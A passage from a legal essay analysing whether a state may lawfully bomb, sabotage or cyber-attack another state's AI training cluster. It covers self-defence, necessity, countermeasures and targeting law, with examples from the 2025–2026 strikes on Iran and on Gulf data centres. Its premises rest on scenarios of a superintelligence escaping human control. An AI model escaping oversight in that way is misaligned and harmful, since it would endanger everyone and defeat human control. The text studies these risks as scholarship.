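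On 28 February 2026 the United States and Israel attacked Iran again, on a much larger scale, and killed its Supreme Leader. Danon told the Council, in remarks that Daily Alert reproduces, that the allies had stopped an existential threat "before it became irreversible". In the United States Mission to the United Nations' *Letter dated 10 March 2026* (2026), Ambassador Michael Waltz again called the operation the latest stage of an ongoing armed conflict. He argued that any analysis of the threat's "imminence, gravity and scope" must take account of decades of Iranian conduct, going back to the seizure of the American embassy in 1979. According to Meletis (2026), in *At the UN the attack on Iran*, Israel's letter invoked the threat to its existence.

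Most lawyers were unconvinced. *An Unserious Justification for an Unnecessary War* (Just Security, 2026), by someone who had helped draft earlier American letters of this kind, rejects the justification. The State Department's legal adviser, Reed Rubinstein, replied in April that the United States was "well within the recognized contours of international law" (*US Legal Adviser Says Iran War Justified by Tehran’s ‘Aggression’ Over Decades*, The Algemeiner, 2026).

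The theory of an ongoing conflict is the strongest part of the American and Israeli case. Once an armed attack has occurred and more are likely to follow, a state may generally use force to prevent the next one without proving anew that each is imminent. Some experts defended the 2025 strikes on this ground. Others replied that Iran had last attacked Israel directly eight months earlier. Either way, the theory does not help A, because B has never fired anything at A, armed anyone against it or threatened to destroy it. Without the earlier attacks, the letters of 2025 and 2026 would consist mainly of a claim that a hostile government was about to obtain a terrible weapon, and the Council rejected that claim in 1981.

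The two wars also show a practical weakness in last-window arguments. A government that wants to attack will tend to believe that its chance is about to disappear. Israel called June 2025 the last opportunity, and President Trump said afterwards that the American strikes had "obliterated" the nuclear sites. Eight months later, both countries were able to strike again and believed they had to.

### Whether practice is loosening the rule

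Governments' reactions to these strikes appear to have softened over time. The Council unanimously condemned the Osirak raid. Few governments commented on the strike in Syria. In 2025 the British representative told the Council that the United States had acted to "alleviate" a serious threat, but avoided saying whether this was lawful. In 2026 some American allies went further. Just Security's *International Reactions to Military Strikes on Iran* (2026) records that the prime ministers of Canada and Australia both said they supported the United States in acting to prevent Iran from obtaining a nuclear weapon, while Britain, France and Germany said only that they had not taken part.

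The Global Centre for the Responsibility to Protect complained that few members of the UN Security Council condemned the first strikes as they did Iran's retaliation. Within two weeks, the Council had adopted *Resolution 2817 (2026)* on Iran's attacks against the Gulf states. The Center for International Policy's *Operation Epic Fury, Regime Change, and the Collapse of Legal Constraint* (2026), an opinion article by the lawyer Davit Khachatryan, argues that such reactions legitimize a theory in which the attacker alone judges what its target might one day be able to do. He writes that this logic "has no limiting principle".

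States can reinterpret a treaty through their practice under it if that practice shows they agree on the new meaning, and custom can shift in a similar way. But the record since 1981 shows no such agreement. Canada and Australia expressed political support for the American action against Iran but did not mention Article 51 in the statements that Just Security quotes. Oman, which had been mediating between the United States and Iran, called the action a violation of international law, according to PBS News' *World reacts as U.S.-Israeli attacks on Iran sprawl into regional war*, and the UN Secretary-General condemned the use of force by both sides. European governments probably stayed silent more because they feared Washington than because they had changed their view of the Charter.

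The letters in which the United States and Israel justified their attacks are better evidence of the law than their allies' silence. Neither state claimed a right to destroy a weapons program merely because it might become dangerous. Both took care to describe past attacks and a conflict already under way, which they would not have needed to do if preventive force were lawful. The rule against preventive force may therefore be loosening only for strikes on a state that has a long record of violence and is close to obtaining a catastrophic weapon. Even if lawyers eventually accept that exception, it would not cover China or the United States as each sees the other, let alone a private company in a country that has been at peace with A for generations.

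### A state's "very survival"

A's lawyers would probably also cite the 1996 opinion on nuclear weapons, in which the judges left open what a state may do when its "very survival" is at stake. Just before that, the judges referred to the "fundamental right of every State to survival". A might argue that a fundamental right to survival must include a right to stop whatever threatens it.

The rest of the sentence is less helpful to A. The judges derived a right to self-defense "in accordance with Article 51" from survival, so the conditions of Article 51 still apply. Elsewhere in the opinion, they agreed unanimously that using nuclear weapons is unlawful if it fails to meet all the requirements of that article. Roscini therefore cites the survival passage under proportionality, not as a separate ground for self-defense.

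The judges also admit in this passage that they could not answer the question, so a state that relies on it can say only that the court did not forbid its conduct. Mohammed Bedjaoui, the court's president, insisted in a separate declaration that the opinion should not be read as leaving open the possibility that nuclear weapons are lawful, and warned against placing a state's survival above that of mankind.

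A could use that warning in its favor. If B's project endangers all of humanity, A is not putting its own survival first, so the usual suspicion of states that plead their own survival seems less warranted. This is a powerful moral argument, but it would need a legal basis other than Article 51, which protects states against armed attacks and was not written for dangers to humanity as a whole.

### When the target can retaliate with nuclear weapons

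Even if A overcomes every earlier difficulty and can prove that an attack is imminent, its strike must still be necessary and proportionate. It is necessary only if nothing short of force would protect A. Roscini notes that A need not have tried the alternatives if it could reasonably expect them to fail. A must, however, refrain from force if the Security Council takes measures that are actually effective, such as a pause in training that inspectors can confirm.

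Lawyers measure proportionality in two ways. The quantitative approach compares the response with the attack. In *Oil Platforms* the court found that destroying two Iranian frigates and other vessels and aircraft was out of proportion to a mine that had damaged one American warship and killed nobody. This comparison is impossible if no attack has happened yet. Most scholars, including Roscini, instead compare the response with its defensive purpose. A raid on one building to prevent the destruction of A looks modest by that measure.

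It looks less modest if B has nuclear weapons. Yudkowsky accepted some risk of a nuclear exchange to stop a large training run. To illustrate the argument, suppose that bombing the cluster carries a 10 percent risk of a nuclear war that would kill 500 million people. The expected death toll is 50 million. If the finished system might kill all eight billion people, the raid saves more lives than it takes, in expectation, once it lowers the chance of extinction by more than 0.625 percentage points. With stakes this large, almost any belief that a strike would help is enough to justify it.

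However, the calculation depends on a number that nobody can measure, and it assumes that the raid works. If B has copied the unfinished model to another site, or can replace 10,000 chips within a few months, A will have risked nuclear war for a short delay. It is hard to call force necessary if it cannot achieve its defensive purpose. The war with Iran also gives reason to doubt that a raid would have a lasting effect, since Waltz, in his letter of March 2026, accused Iran of trying to rebuild the program that American bombers had attacked the previous June.

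It is not settled whether proportionality takes account of the enemy's likely retaliation. A could argue that B alone would be responsible for a nuclear response, which would be grossly disproportionate to the loss of a data center. A would be right about blame, but the test covers the effects of the defensive action, and a government that foresees millions of deaths in third countries cannot sensibly treat them as irrelevant merely because another state would fire the missiles. Self-defense is also meant to protect the state that uses it, so a raid that leaves A's people more likely to die has failed as self-defense.

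### A's own laboratories

Every premise of the argument applies equally to A if A also trains large models. A's companies could lose control of a system, its government could seek dominance, and B's last chance to prevent either would come while A's cluster was still running. B could therefore make the same self-defense claim against A in its own letter to the Security Council.

Self-defense is a right to resist unlawful force, so two states cannot both hold it against each other at the same time. An American military tribunal at Nuremberg stated in 1949 that "there can be no self-defense against self-defense". Treating the training of a superintelligence as an armed attack would contradict this principle. If states A and B were both training one, each would be attacking the other by continuing its research, and each would have the right to bomb the other's laboratories. In practice, the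 state that bombed first would have the advantage, whereas MAIM is meant to create stable deterrence.

A could try to break the symmetry by claiming that its engineers are careful and its government peaceful, but B would say the same, and neither could prove it. A coalition that had actually closed its large clusters would be in a better position, because B could not accuse it of the conduct it wanted to stop. This is an important advantage of the draft treaty over MAIM, under which the rivals keep racing while they threaten each other. Even then, A would have to identify the armed attack that B was about to commit. If it could not, A's missile strike would be the first armed attack in the dispute, and B would have the right of self-defense.

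## Necessity, countermeasures and covert sabotage

If B has not consented, the Security Council has not authorized force and nobody can point to an armed attack, A can still turn to two lesser pleas in the International Law Commission's 2001 Articles on State Responsibility. A state pleads necessity when it claims that it had to break an obligation to avert a grave and imminent peril. It takes a countermeasure when it breaks an obligation to make another state end its own breach. The commission designed neither plea for bombing, and both help A much more if it interferes with the cluster by means short of force.

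### The plea of necessity

Article 25 of the commission's articles allows the plea only if several conditions are all met:

- The act is the only way to protect an essential interest against a grave and imminent peril.
- It does not seriously impair an essential interest of the state to which the obligation is owed, or of the international community as a whole.
- The obligation itself does not exclude the plea.
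- The state that pleads necessity has not contributed to the situation.

Necessity does not require wrongdoing by B, so A could in principle plead it even if B never signed an AI treaty. This also makes the plea easy to abuse. In August 1914 Germany invoked necessity to justify invading neutral Belgium, and its chancellor told parliament that necessity knows no law. The commission calls this perhaps the classic abuse, and it tried to discourage others by wording Article 25 as a prohibition with exceptions.

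The leading case on necessity arose from a 1977 agreement between Hungary and Czechoslovakia to build a joint system of dams, locks and power plants on the Danube, at Gabčíkovo and Nagymaros. In 1989 Hungary stopped its share of the work because it feared for the region's groundwater and wildlife and for Budapest's drinking water. In 1997 the International Court of Justice accepted that customary law recognizes necessity and readily agreed that Hungary's environment was an essential interest, but it still ruled against Hungary.

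The judges held that uncertainty about the project's effects, however serious, could not establish a peril. "[M]ere apprehension" was not enough, and an imminent peril had to be much more than possible. Hungary's scientists had weakened its case by writing in June 1989 that a trustworthy forecast would need at least five years of monitoring after the works at Gabčíkovo were finished. Hungary also had alternatives. It could have discharged gravel into the river to protect the riverbed, or treated the river water before supplying it to Budapest. Treatment would have cost more, but the judges did not consider that decisive.

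Under one passage in the judgment, a distant peril can still be imminent if, when the state acts, the evidence establishes that the peril is "certain and inevitable". This test is looser about timing than the *Caroline* formula for self-defense but stricter about probability. The title of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, is almost exactly the claim A would need to prove. If A could prove it, and prove that this run would produce a superintelligence, the peril would count as imminent however far off it was.

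According to Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025), in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, most experts who warn of extinction do not claim that it is highly probable, only that the risk is unclear and so cannot be discounted. That is a good reason for caution, but under the Gabčíkovo judgment it would defeat a plea of necessity. A state pleading necessity also could not expect the court to settle the scientific dispute in its favor. In 1997 the judges declined to decide whose studies were better, because Hungary had not shown an imminent peril in any case.

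A would also have to explain why inspections, sanctions or a halt in chip supplies could not have worked. The commission's commentary counts cooperation through international organizations among the alternatives. If A's own companies are racing to build the same technology, B can reply that A helped to create the emergency. Under MAIM, whichever rival was hit could usually make this reply.

A state that successfully pleads necessity may still owe compensation. Hungary acknowledged that it would have to compensate its partner even if the judges accepted its plea. At the draft AI treaty's price of about $31,000 a chip, compensation for B's 10,000 chips would be more than $300 million.

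### Whether necessity can excuse force

Most lawyers regard the ban on force as a peremptory norm, and Article 26 allows no excuse for breaching one, so in their view A's missile strike is unlawful however grave the peril. According to the commission's commentary, Article 25 is also not meant to cover conduct that the rules on force already regulate. The UN Charter therefore governs whether an emergency justifies bombing, and it permits force in self-defense or with Security Council authorization.

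A minority of lawyers would exempt small operations from the bar. In 1980 the commission, working from a draft by the Italian jurist Roberto Ago, discussed brief, limited incursions into a state to remove a danger that the state had failed in its duty to remove. It left open whether necessity might excuse them, on the theory that only aggression breaches a peremptory norm. A's raid fits this description better than anything in the final text of 2001. In 1999 Belgium pleaded necessity as a fallback defense of NATO's bombing of Yugoslavia, but the International Court of Justice found that it had no jurisdiction and never ruled on the argument.

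A could add that one raid on one building is too small to be aggression. Bombardment normally counts as aggression, but the General Assembly's definition lets the Security Council conclude that a particular act was not grave enough. Even if A won this point, it would have to show that the Charter does not exclude a plea of necessity, and the Charter's own exceptions for emergencies suggest that it does exclude one. No international court has excused an attack on another state's territory as necessity.

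### The *Torrey Canyon*

A's lawyers would probably cite the wreck of the *Torrey Canyon*, a Liberian tanker carrying about 119,000 tons of crude oil. It ran aground off Cornwall, outside British territorial waters, on 18 March 1967. Ships sprayed detergent on the slick and a salvage company tried to refloat the tanker, but its hull broke. The British government then sent aircraft to bomb the wreck and burn the remaining oil. No government protested, and the commission cites the episode as support for the plea of necessity.

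Britain's bombing of the tanker resembles a strike on B's cluster in that a government, in peacetime, bombed foreign private property to prevent harm to its own territory. But the tanker was on the high seas, so the bombs did not land on another state's territory. The oil was already in the water, so Britain did not have to predict a disaster, and it had tried other methods for ten days. The ship was also a wreck that Liberia had little reason to defend, whereas B's cluster is a working facility with staff inside. If the tanker had gone aground in a French harbor and France had refused help, Britain could hardly have bombed it there.

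The episode is also a weak legal precedent, because Britain stressed the extreme danger but offered no legal justification. Governments later wrote a specific rule in a 1969 convention, which lets coastal states act on the high seas against serious oil pollution after a shipping accident, normally after consulting the state whose flag the ship flies. The convention does not let them act inside another state's territory.

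### The claimed duty to regulate AI

A countermeasure requires a prior breach by B. If B is a party to the AI treaty, the forbidden training run is the breach. If B never joined, A needs a rule that binds B anyway, and Druzin and colleagues propose one. Their argument has three steps:

1. Under the precautionary principle, a state should not postpone preventive measures against serious and irreversible harm merely because the science is uncertain. They regard this as a general principle of international law.
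2. Human rights law obliges states to take active steps to protect life.
3. States must therefore regulate AI to reduce the risk of human extinction, even though nobody knows how large that risk is.

They argue that current rules do not meet this obligation. For example, the European Union's AI Act and the Council of Europe's 2024 convention on AI do not directly address extinction.

This argument is useful to A because it starts from the uncertainty that would defeat a plea of necessity. But lawyers still debate the exact content of the precautionary principle, as Druzin and colleagues acknowledge. A state also usually owes its human rights duties to people under its jurisdiction, and A's population is not under B's. Finally, a duty to regulate does not require B to forbid every run above 10²⁴ FLOP. If B has licensed the company and sends its own inspectors, it can say that it has complied.

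A might do better with an older rule, stated in the Corfu Channel case, that a state must not knowingly let its territory be used for acts that violate other states' rights. In Gabčíkovo, the International Court of Justice repeated that states must ensure that activities under their control respect the environment of other states. A could argue that a runaway AI system poses a comparable cross-border danger. But these duties require reasonable care, so B would breach them by ignoring a known danger, not simply by hosting a large cluster.

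### What a countermeasure allows

Once B is in breach, A may suspend some of its own obligations toward B. It could cancel landing rights that B's airlines hold under a treaty, freeze the B government's assets, or withhold chips it promised under a trade agreement. (If A never promised the chips, it needs no legal justification for refusing to sell them.) A doesn't need the Security Council's approval for any of this, so it can act even if B is a permanent member with a veto.

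The commission normally requires A to demand that B comply and to offer to negotiate, though A may take urgent measures to preserve its rights. The measures must be proportionate and, as far as possible, reversible. They must aim to change B's conduct rather than punish B, and must end when B complies. A also acts at its own risk, because its measures are unlawful if B had broken no rule.

The right to take countermeasures belongs to the injured state, but a breach of a duty to protect human life in general may not injure any particular state. In 2001 the commission left open whether other states may take countermeasures over a duty owed to everyone, calling the practice "embryonic". A treaty could settle this among its parties by stating that a forbidden training run injures all of them.

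Whatever B's breach, A could not lawfully respond with missiles. Under Article 50, countermeasures must still respect the ban on force, and the UN General Assembly had already declared in 1970 that states must refrain from reprisals involving force. In the 2003 *Oil Platforms* case, Judge Bruno Simma argued in a separate opinion that a state may use limited force in reply to force that falls short of an armed attack. That view is controversial, and it would not help A because B's training run is not force of any kind.

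### Britain's minesweepers

The Corfu Channel case is also the clearest example of a wronged state enforcing its rights itself. The International Court of Justice held Albania responsible, by eleven votes to five, for the mine explosions that had killed British sailors. But it ruled unanimously against Britain's minesweeping operation, so Albania's responsibility for the explosions did not give Britain a right to enter Albanian waters to sweep for mines.

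The International Court of Justice treated the earlier British voyage on 22 October differently. The four warships sailed through the strait with their crews at action stations, partly to test Albania's attitude, after an Albanian battery had fired at British cruisers in May. The court found no violation, by fourteen votes to two, because Britain already had a right of passage and was exercising it. A has no comparable right to enter B's data center, so it could not present a raid as the exercise of a right that B had wrongly denied.

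Britain had also cited Greece's permission for the sweep. Under an agreement between Britain, France, the Soviet Union and the United States, a regional board had allotted the channel to Greece for mine clearance. The judges were not convinced, partly because nobody had consulted Albania about its own waters. A coalition that appointed itself to police data centers in non-party states would face the same objection.

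In the Corfu Channel case, Albania asked only for a declaration that Britain's minesweeping was unlawful, and the judges considered that sufficient. Like Britain, State A might receive some credit for the other state's misconduct, but destroying a building is more serious than removing mines.

### How the law classifies sabotage

A may sabotage the training run without bombing anything, as on the lower steps of the escalation ladder that Hendrycks and colleagues describe. The law classifies such acts mainly by their effects. If A burns down the data center through a cyberattack, it has used force, just as it would have if its agents had set the fire.

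The standard guide is the *Tallinn Manual 2.0* of 2017, which legal experts wrote at the invitation of a NATO-affiliated cyber defense center in Estonia. It does not bind states, but government lawyers consult it. Under the manual, a cyber operation is a use of force if its scale and effects are comparable to those of a non-cyber operation that would qualify. For doubtful cases the experts list eight factors: severity, immediacy, directness, invasiveness, how measurable the effects are, military character, state involvement, and whether international law normally permits acts of that type. Severity matters most. The experts use these factors to predict how governments would judge an operation, not as a formal legal test.

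Their best-known test case is Stuxnet, a computer worm discovered in 2010 that is thought to have damaged about a thousand centrifuges at Iran's Natanz enrichment plant. Press investigations attributed it to the United States and Israel, neither of which has officially accepted responsibility. The manual's first edition classed Stuxnet as a use of force because it physically damaged equipment, but its experts disagreed about whether Stuxnet was also an armed attack. Iran complained publicly but did not claim a right of self-defense before the Security Council.

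Applied to B's cluster, these standards give roughly the following results.

| What A does | Likely classification | Could it be a countermeasure? |
|---|---|---|
| Copies files to learn what the company is training | Usually no breach in itself, though some states disagree | Yes, if it needs an excuse |
| Makes the cluster unusable for a few days, without damage | Probably a breach of sovereignty; perhaps unlawful intervention | Yes, if B is in breach and A meets the conditions |
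| Corrupts the run so that the finished model performs poorly | The same | Doubtful, especially if the harm is secret or permanent |
| Ruins the chips so that the company has to replace them | Breach of sovereignty and probably a use of force | Probably not |
| Causes a fire that destroys the building or kills staff | Use of force and very plausibly an armed attack | No |

States disagree most about the middle of the table. Since 2018 the British government has held that sovereignty is not a separate rule in cyberspace, so an operation that is neither force nor intervention breaks no general prohibition. France said in 2019 that an unauthorized intrusion into its systems may violate its sovereignty. The African Union went further in 2024, saying that it is unlawful for a state to access computer infrastructure on another state's territory without authorization, which would cover even some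 spying. On the British view, A might corrupt the run without breaking any rule, but B is unlikely to share that view.

Unlawful intervention is narrower than a breach of sovereignty. It requires coercion over a matter that a state may decide freely, such as its economic policy. If B never joined the AI treaty, it may generally decide whether to allow large training runs, so stopping one by sabotage looks like intervention. If B is a party, it has given up that freedom, and A has a good argument that its sabotage was not intervention, though the sabotage may still have breached B's sovereignty.

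The line between sabotage and force is also less firm than it appears in the table. France and the Netherlands have said that an operation without physical damage might count as force, for instance if its economic effects were very serious. A government that took this view could make the same argument about the loss of a very expensive training run. The United States recognizes no gap between force and armed attack, so if B is the United States and A ruins 10,000 of its chips, Washington may claim a right to respond with armed force.

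### Secret operations

Secrecy makes it harder for the targeted state to prove what the attacking state did, but it does not change whether the attacking state had a right to do it. In July 1985 French agents sank the *Rainbow Warrior*, a Greenpeace ship, in Auckland harbor and killed a photographer on board. France at first denied involvement, then admitted it two months later. In 1986 the UN Secretary-General, whom both governments had asked to settle the dispute, ruled that France should apologize to New Zealand and pay it $7 million, even though the ship was private property and the operation was covert.

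Secrecy can even deprive A of a defense. A countermeasure is supposed to persuade B to comply with its obligations. If the company's engineers blame a software error for the failed run, B has received no demand and has no reason to change its conduct, and the company will probably start again. Britain denies that a state must always give warning before a countermeasure in cyberspace. That position might excuse a surprise operation, but it does not easily cover one that A never intends to acknowledge. A would also have to admit the act to defend it, because a state that relies on one of these pleas must prove the facts behind it.

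Openly and temporarily interrupting the run is therefore much easier to justify than secretly corrupting the model. A could announce that it had halted the run, state which obligation B had broken, and offer to end the interruption once inspectors entered the building. The company would lose time but keep its chips and its unfinished model. If A instead ruined months of work, B could reasonably call that punishment.

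If B has broken no rule, A cannot take countermeasures, but it can plead necessity more easily if it gives up force, because the peremptory ban on force no longer blocks the plea. Governments including those of Germany and the Netherlands accept that a state may invoke necessity for cyber operations in narrow circumstances. A brief interruption also harms B's interests less than a missile strike would. A would still have to prove a grave and imminent peril and show that it had no other way to avert it, which Hungary failed to do. Even so, necessity is probably A's best fallback argument against a non-party that refuses every inspection while its system shows signs of escaping control.

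Parties to an AI treaty could make such an operation lawful more directly by consenting to it in advance. Consent to a temporary, harmless shutdown would not conflict with the peremptory ban on force, so it would avoid the most serious objection to standing consent for airstrikes. Article XII loses this advantage because it covers cyber sabotage and military strikes with the same permission. A separate clause on temporary shutdowns that required a warning to B and let inspectors enter afterwards would be considerably easier to defend.

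## Whether a data center may be attacked at all

Even if A has a lawful ground for force, such as an attack by B or a Security Council authorization of "all necessary means", it must choose its targets under the law of armed conflict. That law permits attacks only on military objectives and treats every other object as civilian. The cluster that supporters of airstrikes most want to destroy is probably a civilian object.

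The law of armed conflict would apply from A's first missile, unless B's government had asked for the strike. If it had, the two states would not be in conflict, and human rights law would protect the company's staff instead. It is less clear whether the Security Council could make the cluster a lawful target by naming it in a resolution. The Council's decisions override ordinary treaties, but most lawyers think the Council must respect peremptory norms, and the International Law Commission's 2022 list of those norms includes the basic rules of the law of armed conflict. A mandate to seize the chips, or to let inspectors disable them, would avoid much of this problem.

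### The definition of a military objective

Article 52(2) of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 supplement to the Geneva Conventions, sets two conditions for an object to count as a military objective. The object must make an "effective contribution to military action" through its nature, location, purpose or use, and destroying, capturing or neutralizing it must offer a "definite military advantage" in the circumstances at the time. CCDCOE's *Military objectives*, an entry in an online guide to cyber law, points out that an object must meet both conditions.

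For a data center, the important words are "use", meaning what it does now, and "purpose", meaning its intended future use. Lawyers disagree about how closely the object must be connected to the fighting. Just Security's analysts quote the US Defense Department's law of war manual, which says the contribution need not be "direct" or "proximate", and an International Law Association study group, which requires a "proximate nexus". The analysts consider this condition fairly easy to meet and the second, a definite advantage, more demanding. The advantage must be concrete and perceptible, not speculative, though it need not be immediate.

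The United States, Israel and Iran never joined the protocol, but the definition binds them as customary law, and the American manual accepts it. An attacker that is unsure whether a normally civilian object has a military use must presume that the object is civilian. A would therefore need evidence of the military use of B's cluster before the raid.

### Proportionality and precautions

An attack on a military objective is still unlawful if the attacker expects it to cause civilian deaths, injuries or damage that would be "excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated". This rule applies to each attack, unlike proportionality in self-defense, which limits the defensive use of force as a whole.

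Article 57 also requires attackers to take precautions. They must do everything feasible to verify the target, choose weapons and methods that spare civilians, and call off an attack if the target turns out to be civilian or the expected harm is excessive. They must give effective warning of attacks that may affect civilians, unless circumstances do not permit it. If several military objectives offer a similar advantage, they must choose the one that endangers civilians least.

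### Data centers that serve armed forces

A data center that stores military intelligence, supports the planning of operations or runs targeting software clearly meets both conditions. UNIDIR's *Clouds of war* (2026), a commentary from the UN's disarmament research institute, agrees with Just Security's analysts that destroying the building can offer a definite advantage even if backup copies of the data exist elsewhere. The analysts add that backups make the advantage smaller, so it justifies less harm to civilians.

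The military use must be current or planned. A center that trained a model for the army last year and now does only civilian work is no longer a military objective. Government ownership alone does not make a center a military objective. The analysts give the example of personnel records for civilian employees, such as park rangers, who have nothing to do with military capabilities.

*AWS in the Cross-Hairs* (Moffet and Travers, 2026), an article on the law blog Opinio Juris, reports that the United States and Israel bombed at least two data centers in Tehran on 5 March 2026. UNN's *Data centers have become new strategic targets in the Middle East war* (2026), citing Bloomberg, describes the sites as linked to the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, a branch of Iran's armed forces. The sites were ordinary military objectives if the Guards ran operations from them, but a link alone does not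 prove that they did. Moffet and Travers found too little public information to judge.

### The Amazon data centers in the Gulf

The test is harder to apply to a commercial cloud, where banks, hospitals and armies may rent space in the same building, as the Iranian strikes on Amazon's data centers in the Gulf show. On 1 March 2026, Shahed 136 drones hit two of Amazon's centers in the United Arab Emirates. They damaged the structures, cut the power and started fires, and the water used to fight the fires did further damage. A drone that landed nearby damaged a third center, in Bahrain. UNIDIR counts all three as targets, but Just Security's analysts think it is unclear whether the drone in Bahrain narrowly missed the center or was aimed at something else.

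Amazon divides each cloud region into separate zones so that one can take over when another fails. The strikes impaired two of the three zones in the Emirates at once, so the usual backup arrangements failed, according to *The Legal and Policy Fallout from Data Center Strikes* (Abuwasel, 2026). Three large banks, including Emirates NBD and First Abu Dhabi Bank, reported outages, as did two payment platforms and the ride-hailing company Careem. AP's *Iranian strikes on Amazon data centers highlight industry’s vulnerability to physical disasters* (2026) called the disruption localized and limited compared with earlier software failures, which had spread worldwide.

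But the data centers were still offline in mid-September, according to Hindustan Times' *The Gulf’s AI Nightmare Came Courtesy of an Iranian Drone* (2026). Some customers' data is permanently lost, judging by the title of Tangermann's *Iran Drone Strikes on Amazon Data Centers Are Permanently Deleting Customer Data* (2026). In July Iran claimed to have destroyed Amazon's main site in Bahrain with cruise missiles, but TechSpot's *Iran claims it destroyed Amazon's main data hub in Bahrain* (2026) found no independent confirmation.

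Iranian state media justified the March strikes by saying that American forces used AI systems hosted by Amazon, such as Anthropic's Claude, for intelligence analysis and war simulations. Even if that is true, it does not by itself make these buildings lawful targets. Just Security's analysts, who leave aside whether Iran could lawfully use force at all, explain that the particular building must itself serve the armed forces, so a military contract with Amazon is not enough. American rules generally keep government data in the United States or on American military premises, and no public evidence shows that any armed force used the centers in the Gulf.

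The analysts conclude that the strikes were unlawful if the centers had no present or almost certain military use, but they do not decide whether that was so. Moffet and Travers go further and call the Iranian attacks "likely war crimes". A lack of public evidence is weak support for that claim, because armed forces seldom reveal where they run their software, and the legal question is what Iran knew when it attacked. But Iranian state television undermined Iran's case by saying that the Guards had attacked "to identify the role of these centres" in supporting the enemy, because an attacker must identify that role before attacking.

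If an army uses part of a commercial data center, the whole building normally becomes a military objective. Lawyers disagree about the civilian servers inside. Suppose a building holds 1,000 servers and an air force rents 50. The United States and Israel hold that losing the other 950 does not count as civilian harm, because a missile cannot separate them from the 50. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian organization that promotes the law of armed conflict, holds that the attacker must weigh their loss and consider a narrower method, such as a cyber operation against the 50. Moffet and Travers take a stricter view. They think bombing such a mixed center may be indiscriminate, since the attacker cannot confine the damage to the military servers.

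Harm outside the building matters on either view if the attacker can foresee it. If a hospital loses its records and patients die, those deaths count, but the inconvenience of losing access to a banking app does not. An attacker may struggle to learn which services depend on a center, because cloud companies guard that information closely. According to Moffet and Travers, a fire at one site in Strasbourg in 2021 took down more than 3.6 million web pages. Few people could have known beforehand which pages depended on that site.

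### A training cluster with no military user

In the running example, B's armed forces do not use the cluster, so destroying it would not weaken them. The AI system the company is training might endanger everyone on Earth, but endangering humanity is not a contribution to military action. Preventing that danger also would not provide a military advantage, which Just Security's analysts define as hindering the enemy's operations or improving one's own.

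Article 56 of Additional Protocol I generally forbids attacks on dams and nuclear power stations, even those that are military objectives, if an attack might release dangerous forces and kill many civilians. The article does not cover data centers, but it gives no support to the idea that a civilian object may be attacked because it is dangerous.

A's best reply is that B's army will use the finished system. "Purpose" covers intended future use, and Moffet and Travers give the example of a facility under an explicit contract to host military AI. If B's defense ministry had commissioned the model to direct its missiles, the cluster would resemble a factory building a weapon, and A would have a good case. But Just Security's analysts say the future military use must be almost certain. The possibility that an army might someday adopt a general-purpose model is not enough, since armies might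 adopt almost any useful software.

The argument from future use is therefore much stronger against a government seeking military dominance than against a private company that might lose control of its system. It could also apply to American laboratories. The analysts cite reports that American forces used a version of Claude during the 2026 war with Iran. If a company's next model were almost certain to go to the same forces, a state already at war with the United States could plausibly call the cluster that trains it a military objective.

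Iran has come close to making such an argument. In April 2026 it threatened to destroy Stargate UAE, a planned AI data center in Abu Dhabi. Days earlier it had accused several American technology companies, including two of the project's backers, Nvidia and Oracle, of supporting military operations against it. Iran was objecting to this alleged military support, not to the risks of advanced AI.

A might instead rely on the American view that military objectives include objects that sustain an enemy's war effort, such as oil exports that pay for it. The United States bombed the Islamic State's oil trucks and stores of cash on this theory. Many governments and scholars reject it because almost any profitable business helps pay for a war through its taxes. B's cluster also cannot sustain a war effort when B is not fighting a war. If B were at war and depended on its AI exports, the theory might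 cover the cluster, but only because of its revenue. By the same reasoning, it might cover a data center with large advertising revenue but would not cover an unprofitable company on the verge of superintelligence.

If A and B are already at war, the two readings give roughly these results:

| What the cluster is doing | Narrower view | American view |
|---|---|---|
| Training a model with no military customer | Civilian | Civilian |
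| Training a model that B's army might adopt someday | Civilian | Civilian |
| Earning the export revenue that pays for B's war | Civilian | Arguably a military objective |
| Training a model that B's army has ordered for its operations | Probably a military objective | Military objective |
| Doing civilian work after training a military model last year | Civilian | Civilian |

Even if the cluster qualified as a military objective, A could not count the eight billion lives it hoped to save under the proportionality rule, because the advantage has to be military. It might not need to count them, since a night raid on an isolated building could kill very few people. The duty to warn would be a bigger problem, because a warning that let engineers leave the building could also give the company time to copy the unfinished model to another site. A could argue that circumstances did not permit a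 warning, but this argument would be weak if A had already given B a public ultimatum.

### Civilian harm under the draft treaty

Article XII of the draft treaty on the If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies website requires states that take Protective Actions to minimize harm to civilians and essential services "wherever practical, subject to mission requirements". This is close to the existing duty to take precautions, which also requires only what is feasible and allows for the needs of the operation.

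The proportionality rule has no such exception. If the expected civilian harm is excessive, the attacker must abandon the attack, even if the mission then fails. Article XII requires Protective Actions to be "necessary and proportionate" to the aim of preventing the forbidden activities, not to the military advantage. A commander who followed only the draft's wording could decide that stopping a superintelligence justified almost any number of civilian deaths. The draft does not claim to replace the law of armed conflict, so the stricter rule would still bind A. Under Article 51(8) of Additional Protocol I, one side's violations do not release the other from its duties toward civilians, so B's breach of the AI treaty would not reduce the protection of the people in or near the building.

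The larger conflict is over the choice of target, because Article XII permits military action to destroy "AI hardware" whether or not anyone uses it for military purposes. The draft defines the term to include chips, networking equipment, power supplies and cooling equipment. Parties to the treaty would thus authorize one another to attack objects that are often civilian, and their agreement would not change the objects' status. Drafters could fix this fairly easily by limiting airstrikes to military objectives, but the clause would then no longer cover B's cluster.

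### Data centers far from cities

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang advise building data centers far from cities, which fits well with Article 58 of Additional Protocol I. Under that article, states must avoid placing military objectives in or near densely populated areas, as far as feasible. A strike on a remote military objective is easier to justify as proportionate because the missile is less likely to kill nearby civilians, whether it hits or misses. The advice is also practical for training clusters, since a training run can take place almost anywhere, while banks and other cloud customers often need servers nearby to avoid delays.

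However, a civilian cluster in a desert is still a civilian object, because distance does not change what it is used for. Putting it there does not mean its owners have agreed to its destruction. Remoteness also does little to protect people who depend on a center's services. If a hospital keeps its records on the servers, an attack endangers its patients however far away the building is.

For those people, separating military computing from civilian computing would help more than moving both into the countryside. Moffet and Travers argue that states already have a duty to separate them physically, and Just Security's analysts suggest several feasible ways to do it, such as the self-contained modular data centers that Amazon supplies to the Defense Department. Article V of the draft treaty would also help. It asks parties to avoid housing AI chips with unrelated computers, so a strike on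 a declared AI facility would be less likely to take a city's banks offline. But a cluster with no military user does not become lawful to attack because separation has made it easier to hit.
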